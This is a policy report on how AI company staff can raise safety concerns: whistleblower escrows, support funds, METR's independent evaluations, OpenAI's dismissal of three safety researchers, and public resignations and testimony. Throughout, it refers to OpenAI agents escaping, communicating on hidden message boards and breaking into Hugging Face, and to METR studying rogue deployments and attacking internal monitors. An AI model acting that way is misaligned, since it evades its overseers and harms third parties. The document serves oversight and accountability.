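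Psst's co-founder, Jennifer Gibson, told the Global Investigative Journalism Network that Psst received about 100 requests for support in its first year, including deposits from 55 employees in a test version of the Safe (*New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*). She said that the system had found at least one match and that most people wanted to talk to a lawyer right away. So far the Safe has mostly been a way to reach a lawyer, and its matching is nearly untested. The 55 depositors are spread across the technology industry and government, so probably fewer than 5% of the people who know about any particular problem have used it. Psst hasn't said how many of them work at frontier AI companies.

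Two of Psst's cases are public. It advised Attaullah Baig, WhatsApp's former head of security, and found him a lawyer who would sue Meta at no cost to him. Baig alleges that Meta ignored major security flaws. Psst also represented a group of former Microsoft employees who disclosed that the company was pitching AI to oil companies while promoting AI as a way to cut carbon emissions. Gibson told TIME that Microsoft couldn't immediately tell which member of the group the information came from. That is decent evidence that whistleblowers are safer in groups, but neither case seems to have begun with a match in the Safe.

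Psst had five employees in August 2025. That month, Jones (2025), in *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight*, reported that its money came from individual donors and an unnamed private technology foundation.

### How an escrow can fail

Delay is the most serious problem with using escrows in AI. If the engineer had deposited a report in late May, it would have stayed in escrow until someone else deposited a matching one. OpenAI's on-call staff came across the message board on 27 June, and a deposit from one of them that day would have produced a match two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. If the second deposit had come on 5 July instead, Psst's lawyers would have had six days before the attack to notice the match, get both people's consent and persuade someone to act. Reporting directly is better for anyone who thinks the danger is urgent.

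Waiting can also cost her money. The Tech Worker Handbook quotes the whistleblower lawyer Stephen Kohn, who warns that the second person to file an identical claim for a reward may get nothing. A colleague who went straight to the SEC would be ahead of her, even if she had placed her information in escrow long before.

The two reports might not have matched. Psst has been working on automatic matching with a Harvard research group, and Applied Social Media Lab's *Identity Verification and Collective Safety with Psst* defines a match as two reports with the same company and the same type of issue, such as "fraud" or "AI safety". The engineer might have chosen "AI safety" and the on-call responder "security". The system could just as easily match unrelated reports, since a complaint about a chatbot's effect on children and a report of escaped agents could both be filed under "AI safety" at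 OpenAI. It would then release both to Psst's lawyers, although neither author has the corroboration she was waiting for. Callisto avoids most of these errors because its users name a person.

A company could also deposit a fake report to find out whether a real one exists. Arun and colleagues think no escrow can entirely prevent this. Their design deters it by tying each deposit to a real identity, which a designated authority learns once there is a match. Honest employees would have to accept the same condition, but GIJN reports that the vast majority of Psst's clients want to stay anonymous.

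Users also have to trust the operator. TIME pointed out that one of Psst's lawyers can decrypt deposits, so an opponent could sue Psst to get the key. Privilege should defeat such a lawsuit, but it wouldn't protect against a hacker or a government that ignores the law.

The Harvard group's answer is to make early disclosure technically difficult. Trapp, in *Selfhood in the Shadows*, explains that the user's device would encrypt the report, split it into fragments and send them to servers run by separate organisations, which would release them only after a match. An intruder who took over one server would learn nothing, and even someone who collected enough fragments would need the recipient's key. A court could in principle order every operator to hand over its fragment, so putting the servers in different countries would help, as Arun and colleagues suggest for their own design.

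The group also worked out ways for an employee to prove where she works without giving her name. In one, software writes a random grocery list, which she emails from her work account to her personal one. Her employer's mail server automatically adds a cryptographic signature, and the software checks the signature and the list. The email looks harmless, but a suspicious company might learn to look for such lists, since the code is public. Another method checks that she is connected to the company's network while disguising which site she is visiting. This method is hard to reconcile with the advice in AIWI's *Psst.org* never to contact Psst over a work network.

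All of these tools are prototypes. In 2026, Psst was still advertising on its *About Us* page for an engineer to build the next version of the Safe.

None of this technology can stop a report's content from identifying its author, and neither can a company's anonymous hotline. A second report helps if it comes from another team, because it widens the list of suspects. If both come from the same team of six, the company only has to find two authors among six people. Arun and colleagues would let each person choose how many others to wait for, and suggest that someone accusing an employer might choose 50. Few secrets at an AI company are known to that many people willing to report them.

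### Help with costs

Three funds help AI whistleblowers pay their costs. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), which the litigator Tyler Whitmer founded in 2024, pays only for legal help. Psst and the Signals Network, a whistleblower support group founded in 2017, can also pay for things like housing and therapy.

| Fund | Where | Costs it can cover | Published figures |
|---|---|---|---|
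| LASST | Legal matters in the US | Lawyers, court costs, technical experts | None known |
| Psst | Worldwide | Legal costs, living expenses, security, mental health care | About 100 requests for support of any kind in its first year |
| The Signals Network | Worldwide | Legal costs, short-term living expenses, security, mental health care | 556 requests and 79 people supported in 2025 |

LASST doesn't require whistleblowers to show financial need. According to AIWI's *LASST*, it can also pay for responding to a subpoena, and it helps whistleblowers' supporters, such as relatives and journalists. It prefers to reimburse expenses rather than pay them upfront, which is difficult for someone who has just lost their salary. LASST's fundraising page describes its court briefs and its campaign over OpenAI's restructuring but mentions no grants to whistleblowers.

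The Signals Network has the longest record of the three. It directly supported about one in seven of the people who asked, according to the figures in its *2025 in Focus*. Those figures cover every sector, and government accounted for 26% of its cases. According to its *Impact Report 2025* (2026), the group concentrates on people who have contributed to published reports of wrongdoing, so it suits an engineer who has gone to a newspaper better than one who has spoken only to a regulator. It also depends on donors. In 2025 it considered cutting its protection programme and fund because requests were rising while fundraising had become harder, according to its *Massive Increase in 2025*.

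AIWI gives no typical grant size because each fund decides case by case, and it lists Psst's cover for outside lawyers as limited. A $200,000 grant would cover the legal fees in most retaliation cases, but it is less than five months' pay for the median Anthropic engineer. None of the three funds offers to replace lost equity.

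## Sharing information with independent evaluators

An employee needs much less of this help if her company has asked her to talk to outsiders. Frontier AI companies sometimes invite an independent evaluator to examine unreleased models and internal records, and tell some of their staff to answer its questions. An engineer can then describe a failed test to a technical expert as part of her job. She may be fired for making the same disclosure without permission, because whistleblower laws rarely protect reports to private nonprofits.

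### How a company lets an evaluator in

METR is a nonprofit that studies whether the developers of the most advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them. It accepts no payment from AI companies, though they give it a lot of free access to their models. Before METR starts work at a company, the two must agree on what METR may see, which employees will deal with it, whom it may interview and what it may publish. The company has more leverage in these negotiations because it can refuse.

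METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI that gave METR more access and editorial freedom than earlier projects had. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their raw chains of thought (the text in which a model reasons before it acts). The companies also told METR how they used and monitored AI internally and how fast it was improving. METR wanted to know whether agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly could start a small one, but couldn't make it very hard to shut down.

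METR first wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could publish, and METR then wrote a public report that didn't need any company's approval. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made minor edits in response. This was an improvement on some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit evaluation reports for approval.

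METR discloses the weaknesses of this arrangement. Any company could leave the pilot before approving the use of its information, and METR would not have announced it, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and then withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymise details about themselves, and METR mentioned a removal only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR states at the top of the report that the companies redacted nothing else of importance, which is useful, but readers have to rely on METR's judgement of importance.

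METR sometimes left out an unflattering claim if it was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It did this partly because it needs companies to keep giving it access. One reader commented under the summary that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation.

Staff can start this kind of work themselves. Some of the report's findings came from a separate project that an Anthropic employee started. A METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities, according to METR's *Updates*. An employee who suspects her company's monitoring is weak might get further by proposing a test like this than by sending another warning, because executives would then have to respond to a result.

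### Six days at OpenAI

Evaluators depend on staff even more when they investigate an incident. On 29 July 2026, METR agreed with OpenAI to study how the agents had behaved during the Hugging Face break-in. Two METR employees, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra, and a contractor, Ryan Greenblatt, produced METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt was then chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, according to its page for the report.

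The team planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, because OpenAI invited the team back twice to fill gaps identified in the team's draft reports. OpenAI had first supplied about 285 agent transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. The team asked how OpenAI had put the data together, and for the third visit OpenAI provided an overlapping set of 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. Together, the two sets contained about 1,300 transcripts. On that visit the team also discovered that "PHASEONE", which it had taken for a stage of a project, usually referred to an agent that had organised much of the work.

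The investigators talked in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could ask for records but couldn't search OpenAI's systems themselves.

| What METR wanted to know | Where the answer came from | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| What the agents told each other | 1.2 million entries from the main message board | Agents also communicated in a few other places |
| What the agents were thinking | About 1,300 transcripts | Most lacked a small amount of the agent's activity |
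| How OpenAI had selected the transcripts | OpenAI's explanations | METR couldn't search the original systems to check |
| Whether agents had used improvised message boards before | Several OpenAI researchers, who said they had since at least May | Outside the agreed scope, so METR mentions it in a footnote |
| How the main model would behave in new tests | No answer | OpenAI had locked the model away, from its own researchers too |

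The fourth row shows that interviews can add information missing from records. METR couldn't have learned from July's records that agents tended to build message boards. OpenAI had already said something similar at the Black Hat conference, but independent accounts from several researchers are better evidence than one company presentation.

OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, including one that OpenAI had requested, about whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the agents' behaviour. They agreed to leave out whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach went, and how good the company's own investigation and planned fixes were. So METR had no mandate to examine the two employees' warning about monitoring, or what happened after a team noticed a message board in May.

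OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the text, although METR had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of its work. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. To protect intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed some figures and details of how it trained and used the main model. These cuts don't seem to have hidden much about the attack.

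The choice of questions mattered more, because METR described in detail what the agents did but hardly covered what OpenAI's managers did. METR also admits that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected its decisions about drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. A day before reaching the agreement with OpenAI, METR had published a proposal for more thorough investigations. These would try to trace an agent's misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether the company's planned remedies would work. The Decoder reports that METR expected a full investigation of this kind to take weeks or months.

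### Why staff hold back from reviewers

METR found the researchers it met at OpenAI forthcoming, but it could not know what they had left out. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) examines a related kind of review, outside checks on whether a company is following its own safety framework. It cites evidence that staff sometimes tell reviewers about problems they haven't mentioned to senior managers. But staff may also withhold or change information.

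Some staff fear retaliation from managers or colleagues, or think that speaking up won't change anything. Others want to protect their pay. Homewood and colleagues cite a study in which people were willing to act dishonestly as a group when they shared the reward. Homewood and colleagues worry that a model release, or a rise in the company's value, could have the same effect on AI company staff. For example, a negative finding before a tender offer could cost everyone involved money.

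Staff also have legal reasons for caution. They may not know whether their confidentiality agreements allow them to answer a reviewer's questions. Their answers could also be evidence that the company knew about a possible harm and failed to respond, which could make it liable for negligence.

Homewood and colleagues suggest several remedies:

- Anonymous surveys and reporting systems
- Private interviews that staff can believe are anonymous
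- Strong protection for whistleblowers
- A clear explanation of what confidentiality agreements cover and what staff should tell reviewers
- Bonuses for complying with the framework and penalties for breaking it

The fourth is the easiest, since a company needs to do little more than write a careful email. Anonymity is harder to provide. If METR had attributed a criticism to one of the nine researchers it met, colleagues could probably have guessed who made it. Reviewers can reduce this risk by also interviewing people who are unlikely to have anything to report, much as Baker and colleagues propose for treaty inspections.

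Bonuses could backfire if everyone gets one when a reviewer finds the company compliant, because all staff would then have a financial reason to hide breaches. A company would do better to reward the people who point out breaches, even when the review goes badly as a result.

Companies also have good reason to control what reviewers learn. Homewood and colleagues describe how someone who found a weakness during a security review later used it to break into cloud storage belonging to the bank Capital One. They recommend recording which files reviewers open, dividing sensitive duties among reviewers, and giving them a single contact inside the company. The contact can save time but could steer reviewers away from the employees with the most to say. Reviewers should therefore be able to choose some interviewees themselves and meet them without a manager or company lawyer present.

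METR's description of its own rules suggests that it takes confidentiality seriously. It sorts information into six levels of sensitivity and refers to unreleased models by codenames such as "playful-panda" (METR, 2026). Only the researchers evaluating a model can see its output. New employees practise deflecting sensitive questions, and staff may not use non-public information when commenting on AI companies. METR also logs slips and near misses and reviews each one. In August 2026 it disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its access keys to public models and probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. These precautions make the authorised route safer for companies, but they also mean that an employee who tells METR something in confidence shouldn't expect the public to hear about it.

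### Conversations without an agreement

Company researchers also talk to outside researchers informally. AI safety is a small field in which people move between companies, nonprofits and government, and often write papers together. For example, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang started a paper on "chain of thought monitorability", or how well people can detect a model's bad behaviour by reading its reasoning. They recruited co-authors from across the industry, and all three later worked at OpenAI. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the letter they published after OpenAI dismissed them, they write that the company used to encourage staff to draw on the expertise of independent safety organisations.

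An OpenAI employee puzzled by the agents' message board in May could have learned a lot from talking for an hour with someone at METR or Redwood, but she might not have known whether she was allowed to.

If a confidentiality agreement covers everything that isn't public, it forbids an engineer from telling a friend that a published method failed when she tried it. Researchers routinely say such things, and managers who want their staff to learn from others have little reason to object. What staff can share in practice therefore depends on custom, which can change without notice. Staff can also reveal information unintentionally. METR warns its staff that even saying they don't have access to a model can do this, because a listener can draw conclusions when they decline to deny having access.

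An outsider can also have more than one role. In August, Greenblatt was investigating the break-in for METR with OpenAI's permission, so an OpenAI employee could discuss unpublished transcripts with him. He also worked for Redwood, which had its own research interests. After METR published its report on 26 August, it would have been much less clear what an employee could still tell him about the transcripts.

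### The dismissals of October 2026

Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR during the break-in investigation. He had worked at Anthropic before joining OpenAI, where he studied monitorability and helped find out why it had declined in the company's Astra models. Balesni was a founding member of Apollo Research, which tests AI models. At OpenAI he worked on alignment evaluations and took part in the break-in investigation. He was also trying to get AI companies to agree on commitments to keep their models' reasoning readable. Wang was an intern at OpenAI in 2019 and led a team at the UK's AI Security Institute before returning to OpenAI in 2025. There she helped lead the company's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

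According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), *The Wall Street Journal* reported on 1 October that OpenAI had dismissed all three for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. Koch quotes a statement in which OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

A more specific account emerged later in October. Constantin writes that OpenAI reportedly dismissed them after checking their personal phones and finding that their chats with Greenblatt used disappearing messages. The chats were on Signal, an encrypted messaging app that can delete messages after a set time. Greenblatt still worked at Redwood at the time of the chats, and METR has since listed him among its staff.

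#### The researchers' letter

The three published their letter on 8 October and addressed it to three groups that oversee or advise on OpenAI's safety and mission, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They responded to several accusations and rumours, which differ from person to person.

Korbak's and Balesni's cases both concern contact with outsiders. The letter argues that Korbak's contact with METR was part of his job, and that he did his best to follow OpenAI's policies as they stood. But nobody had run an investigation like this before, and "internal policies were being developed in real time". According to the letter, Balesni discussed his work on commitments between companies with board members and top executives, kept his managers informed, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.

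In Wang's case, as the letter describes it, OpenAI had given her access to an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but IT failed to do so. The executive's messages appeared in her inbox among her own, and she opened a sensitive one by accident. She says she told the executive within minutes and asked IT again to remove her access.

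All three deny being the source of an article in The Information about supposed new model designs that would be harder to monitor. They point out that the article damaged their efforts to get companies to limit such designs. They had also heard a rumour that someone had shared a board-level memo, but say OpenAI never raised it with them. They ask OpenAI to keep its promises to outside evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning readable, and to explain clearly how employees may work with external safety organisations.

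#### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI replied on X the next day that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", and that an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*). The company called their conduct a breach of trust, but didn't say what information they had mishandled.

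Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, without giving details. According to Koch, Balesni wrote that OpenAI had told him he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". Balesni believes the company dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests.

OpenAI and the researchers disagree most directly about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI describes its policies as clear, while the researchers say people were still writing them. Both could be right about different rules. OpenAI might have had a clear ban on sending certain documents outside the company, but no clear rule about what its contact for METR could say in a conversation.

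The disappearing messages are weak evidence by themselves. Many people who care about security turn them on for every chat, and the setting doesn't show what anybody wrote. Still, OpenAI had reason to want its staff to keep messages about the break-in, since regulators and courts were likely to ask for them. An employee who discusses confidential work in disappearing messages also destroys what could have been his best defence.

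#### The letter from Congress

On 29 October, twenty House Democrats led by Greg Casar wrote to Altman about "apparent whistleblowers" at OpenAI. According to Constantin, they asked 11 sets of questions, including what the three had shared, with whom, and why OpenAI considered it grounds for dismissal. They also asked whether it had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They asked Altman to promise not to dismiss staff who share safety information, and to keep OpenAI's pause on its most capable models until there was independent oversight.

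The letter set a deadline of 13 November, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have answered publicly by early December. It could have replied privately. It could also ignore the letter, because a letter from members of Congress isn't a subpoena.

| Question | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Did OpenAI dismiss the three after an internal investigation? | Agreed |
| Had OpenAI asked METR to investigate the break-in? | Agreed |
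| Did the three break OpenAI's policies? | Disputed |
| Were those policies clear at the time? | Disputed |
| Did their safety work or opinions contribute to the dismissals? | Disputed |
| What information does OpenAI say each of them mishandled? | Unknown |
| What did the Signal messages say, and when did they send them? | Unknown |
| Did they agree to let OpenAI check their phones? | Unknown |
| Has OpenAI kept on other staff who did similar things? | Unknown |
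| Have any of the three taken legal action? | Unknown |

"Whistleblower" may be the wrong word for the three. They say they did their jobs and never gave OpenAI's confidential information to outsiders (presumably not counting what OpenAI had authorised METR to see). If so, they made no secret disclosure of wrongdoing. This helps them answer OpenAI's accusation, but it could make a whistleblower lawsuit harder, because they would need to identify a protected report that OpenAI punished them for making. An internal complaint to a manager about a breach of the law might count, but their letter doesn't mention one.

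The effect on other staff is the same whether or not OpenAI is right. If it is right, it could have reassured them by describing the forbidden conduct in general terms, without revealing secrets. A statement like "They sent an outsider unreleased training details after we told them not to" would frighten few people who talk to METR for legitimate reasons. With "They violated clear policies", every employee has to guess which policies, and the safest course is to stop talking to outsiders.

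### What a written rule would have settled

OpenAI could have avoided much of this dispute with a short set of rules, agreed before METR arrived:

1. A dated document names the outsiders an employee may talk to, the subjects they may discuss, and the day the permission ends.
2. Written conversations take place on a system that keeps the messages.
3. The employee records each contact in one line, with the date, the person and the subject.
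4. A named colleague answers questions about what staff may share, in writing, within a working day.

Homewood and colleagues recommend that reviewers and staff meet at the start of a review to set expectations. That meeting would be a good time to introduce such rules.

| | What is in dispute | What would have settled it |
|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Whether he communicated with METR in a way OpenAI allowed | The list of approved people and subjects, and the saved messages |
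| Balesni | Whether he had permission for what he told outside organisations | Written approval of the project, and copies of what he sent |
| Wang | Whether she opened an executive's email by accident | Her requests to IT, and the times at which she opened and reported the email |

The rules would have been most useful in Korbak's case, where they would have shown whether his permission to talk to METR included Greenblatt, who worked for another organisation, and whether it continued after the report came out. OpenAI would have a much stronger case if Korbak used disappearing messages despite a written ban. Without one, it would have to explain what else he did wrong.

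The problem in Balesni's case is that he seems to have decided for himself which details were sensitive. His managers could know about and support a project without approving each document. A second person should check anything an employee sends outside the company, because someone who has worked with secret information for months easily forgets which parts are secret.

If Wang's account is correct, OpenAI's IT records should already support it. An outside lawyer could probably check those records in a day, without any new rule for talking to evaluators.

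No rule can establish why OpenAI really dismissed them, but a log would also help show the reason. If it showed that twenty other employees had talked to outsiders in the same way and kept their jobs, the company would need to explain the difference.

Rules requiring employees to log their contacts with outsiders have two serious drawbacks. Managers can use the log to see who talks to the company's critics, and more rules make it easier to find one that an unwelcome employee has broken. The board's safety committee or an outside lawyer could keep the log, and open an entry only to investigate a specific allegation. The rules shouldn't cover discussions of published research, or conversations with an employee's own lawyer or a government authority. An employee who fails to record a conversation for the first time should get a reminder. METR's practice of reviewing slips to learn from them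 is a better model for honest mistakes than dismissal, though a company may have to dismiss someone who deliberately leaks secrets.

Before starting work, evaluators such as METR could ask the company to promise in writing that it won't punish anyone for answering their questions in good faith. METR could then report whether the company had agreed, as it already reports on redactions. It has limited power to insist because it depends on being invited, but a company that wants credit for an independent investigation would find it embarrassing to refuse.

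### The White House accord and employee-like access

OpenAI dismissed the researchers just after promising outsiders more access. On 12 September, Altman said it was a great idea to give independent evaluators "employee-like access". In their letter, the three researchers treat this as a public commitment to ongoing access. At the end of the month, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Its four voluntary commitments for AI companies include working with an independent external auditor or evaluator. President Trump described the accord as "morally binding". Koch and his co-authors report that OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days after Brockman signed.

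They argue that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then dismissed people for allegedly doing so. The contrast is a little unfair, since a company can sincerely want evaluators to get information through an agreed process and still object when employees bypass it. But OpenAI hasn't explained what its process was, and one of the people it dismissed had been responsible for making the process work.

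OpenAI hasn't cut off evaluators altogether. On 22 October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring misaligned agents and found several new vulnerabilities. The results came out after the dismissals, which is a good sign, but the work may have started before them.

Employee-like access would go well beyond what METR had in August. An OpenAI employee can ask a colleague about something odd, follow an internal discussion for months, and look for records nobody has mentioned to her. METR's investigators had six days, a list of seven questions and the data OpenAI gave them. An evaluator with an employee's access since the spring might have heard about the message board in May and recognised it when on-call staff found it again on 27 June. Conversations researchers now have informally would also become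 part of the evaluator's normal work, so staff would have less reason to use private chats.

However, access doesn't include a right to publish. An evaluator who accepts an employee's confidentiality duties along with an employee's access could learn far more than METR did but be allowed to tell the public less. The contract should let evaluators publish their conclusions without the company's approval, say what kind of information the company has redacted, and go directly to a regulator if they find a serious danger. Evaluators who work in a company's offices for months may also grow reluctant to criticise people they like. Rotating them would help, although each newcomer would need time to learn how the company works.

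The White House accord, as Koch and his co-authors describe it, settles none of these details. A company could meet its commitment by inviting one evaluator to spend a few days on one model, and would face no legal penalty for doing less. Companies could make the commitment enforceable by putting it in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires them to publish and follow. The law would then protect an employee in California who told the state that her company had shut evaluators out.

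## Resignations, open letters, testimony and court filings

An employee can also bypass evaluators and regulators and speak directly to the public. She needs no invitation, but in the United States she gets almost no legal protection for it, and her confidentiality agreement still applies. Saying "my team skipped a test in March" might reveal a secret, so most public statements by AI company staff are opinions about risk, such as "I think this technology could kill us", which reveal no secrets but give the audience little to check. Resignations, joint letters, court filings and watchdogs' dossiers differ a good deal in how much checkable information they provide.

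### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and the AI industry. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He wrote that both companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that improves itself.

The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that his argument was more careful than that phrase suggests. Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he didn't call it fake. He thought researchers who saw the hazards carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

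Coxon gave up money to make his warning public. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. If his pay was like the median Anthropic engineer's, his first six months of equity would have been worth roughly $120,000 to $160,000. That is much less than Kokotajlo risked in 2024, though Coxon also gave up whatever he would have earned later. He still owns OpenAI equity, which could lose value if people act on his warning.

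His post made two claims. The first was that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and admit this more freely in private. Several of his colleagues quickly confirmed this under their own names. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years above 10%, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic research lead, wrote that more senior employees tend to be more concerned. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (Axios, 2026) includes both replies.

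The second claim, that neither company is acting responsibly, is a judgement. Coxon told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its competitors but feared that it would, which leaves an investigator little to investigate. Hubinger's 10% is also a personal estimate, and other serious researchers put the figure far lower.

#### A hundred million views

Coxon's post had over 100 million views within days, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), and soon more than 150 million, according to Fortune (2026). When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, his post saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" got 6.1 million views. Outsiders arguably learned more from Leike's post than from Coxon's, because Leike had led a safety team at OpenAI and was criticizing how the company behaved.

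Lichtenberg thinks Coxon drew his audience mainly because of the timing. Public opinion had turned against data centres in early 2026, and by September 64% of people in one poll opposed building them rapidly. He also suggests that an "availability cascade" contributed, in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it. A cascade can spread true warnings as easily as false ones, so the size of Coxon's audience is not evidence for or against his claims.

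Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at both OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within about a week in February 2026. Mrinank Sharma, of Anthropic's safeguards team, warned that "the world is in peril" and got about a million views in two days. PC Gamer made fun of his letter and quoted a commenter who called the AI safety resignation letter "a distinct literary genre". The joke is unkind but partly fair, because a resignation that names no incident gives an investigator nowhere to start.

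#### The response in Congress

Within three days of Coxon's post, dozens of members of Congress, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) lists their proposals. Ted Lieu promoted his bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a select committee on AI, and the Republican Anna Paulina Luna wanted a special session. Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders said they would soon introduce a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence.

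Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) observed that the reaction was broader than after earlier warnings from staff. But the Republican leaders of the House showed no sign of urgency, and the House had only four more days in session before the election. One senior Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Coxon had given Congress his belief without reporting a specific incident, so its members could only argue about whether they agreed with him.

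### Testimony in New York

On 5 October the New York City Council held a hearing on AI with all 51 members, its first such hearing since 2022. Coxon came voluntarily. Kokotajlo, who now runs the AI Futures Project, and Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind researcher who co-wrote Koch's opinion piece, testified remotely under subpoena. A subpoena can help a witness who has signed a confidentiality agreement, because the company has weaker grounds to object to an answer the law required.

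In *‘More likely than not that humanity loses control’*, Stan (2026) reported statements by the three that ranged from accounts of events they had taken part in to guesses about the fate of humanity.

| Witness | Claim | Kind of claim | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner | Google signed a Pentagon deal while senior policy staff were still reviewing 25 pages of terms and oversight measures he had proposed | Fact, from someone involved | Emails and the date of the contract |
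| Coxon | Most of the companies' code now comes from AI, and people have stopped reviewing it with much care | Fact, though "much care" is vague | Code review records |
| Kokotajlo | OpenAI took days to find out about its agents' escape | Fact, second-hand | OpenAI's technical report |
| Kokotajlo | AI companies are poor at spotting misaligned AI and getting worse | Expert judgement | Repeated tests of their monitoring |
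| Coxon | Humanity will more likely than not lose control of AI | Opinion about the future | Nothing available now |
| Turner | The chance of an AI takeover is roughly one in three | Opinion about the future | Nothing available now |

Kokotajlo left OpenAI two years before the Hugging Face break-in, so he knew about it only from outside. OpenAI's timeline supports him, since its alarm went off 11 days after the agents reached the internet. Turner's account is better evidence because he was there. But he had already published it in an essay in July, so the subpoena doesn't seem to have revealed anything he was withholding.

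Coxon's remark about code was probably the most useful thing the Council heard, since representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta also testified that day and could have responded to it. The Council's speaker, Julie Menin, instead asked each of them to quantify the risk of the worst catastrophe. Morgan Dwyer of OpenAI replied, "I don't know", and said that even a 1% chance would be unacceptable. Menin called the response "flippant at best" (Izaguirre, 2026, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*). No one could have answered her question well, but the companies could have said what share of AI-written code a person reads before it runs, and the Council could then have asked for the records.

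The Council was considering ten bills on AI, including one sponsored by Menin that would give whistleblowers part of the fines that result from their reports. SpaceX's AI unit, formerly xAI, ignored its subpoena, and Menin said she would go to court. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to appear only after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

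### Warnings before a share sale

Some critics think frightening statements are a form of advertising. A company whose staff say it is building something powerful enough to end humanity may look like a good investment, and the regulation such statements encourage may favor large companies over small ones. The charge mattered more by October 2026 because Anthropic was about to list its shares.

On the day of the New York hearing, the Republican senator Bernie Moreno made nearly the opposite complaint in a letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He asked how Anthropic could invite Americans to invest their savings while warning that its product might lead to their extinction (Stan 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’*). Moreno wrote that investors were discussing a valuation of close to $2 trillion, about 42 times the company's revenue. He cited Coxon and Hubinger, as well as Amodei's remark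 that he agreed with Coxon "on far more than I disagree with him".

Coxon has a good answer to the first charge. He told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation", because he had left before his equity vested. Hubinger and Marks could still gain if they hold Anthropic shares, as most of its staff presumably do. But Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was "not clearly on track" to solve its central safety problem, which a company would be unlikely to say as marketing. Axios also said that its reporters had talked to dozens of people inside these companies for months and found them increasingly worried.

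That is decent evidence of sincerity, but sincere people can be wrong, and they can also profit if investors are impressed. Motive matters so much here because there is so little other evidence. If Coxon is asked how carefully Anthropic reviews its code, someone can check his answer against the company's records, regardless of what he owns. Nobody can check a prediction that humanity will lose control of AI that way, so an audience asks who profits from it instead.

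The part of the charge about regulation is harder to answer, especially when executives join in, as they did in July 2026 in the largest public letter that AI company staff have signed.

### Pacing the Frontier

*Pacing the Frontier* appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The signers warned that AI companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support international work on the technology and rules needed to control the speed of automated AI development.

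The workers in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The article quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, as saying that they wanted the option of a pause rather than a pause itself, with some way to verify that every company and country was keeping to it.

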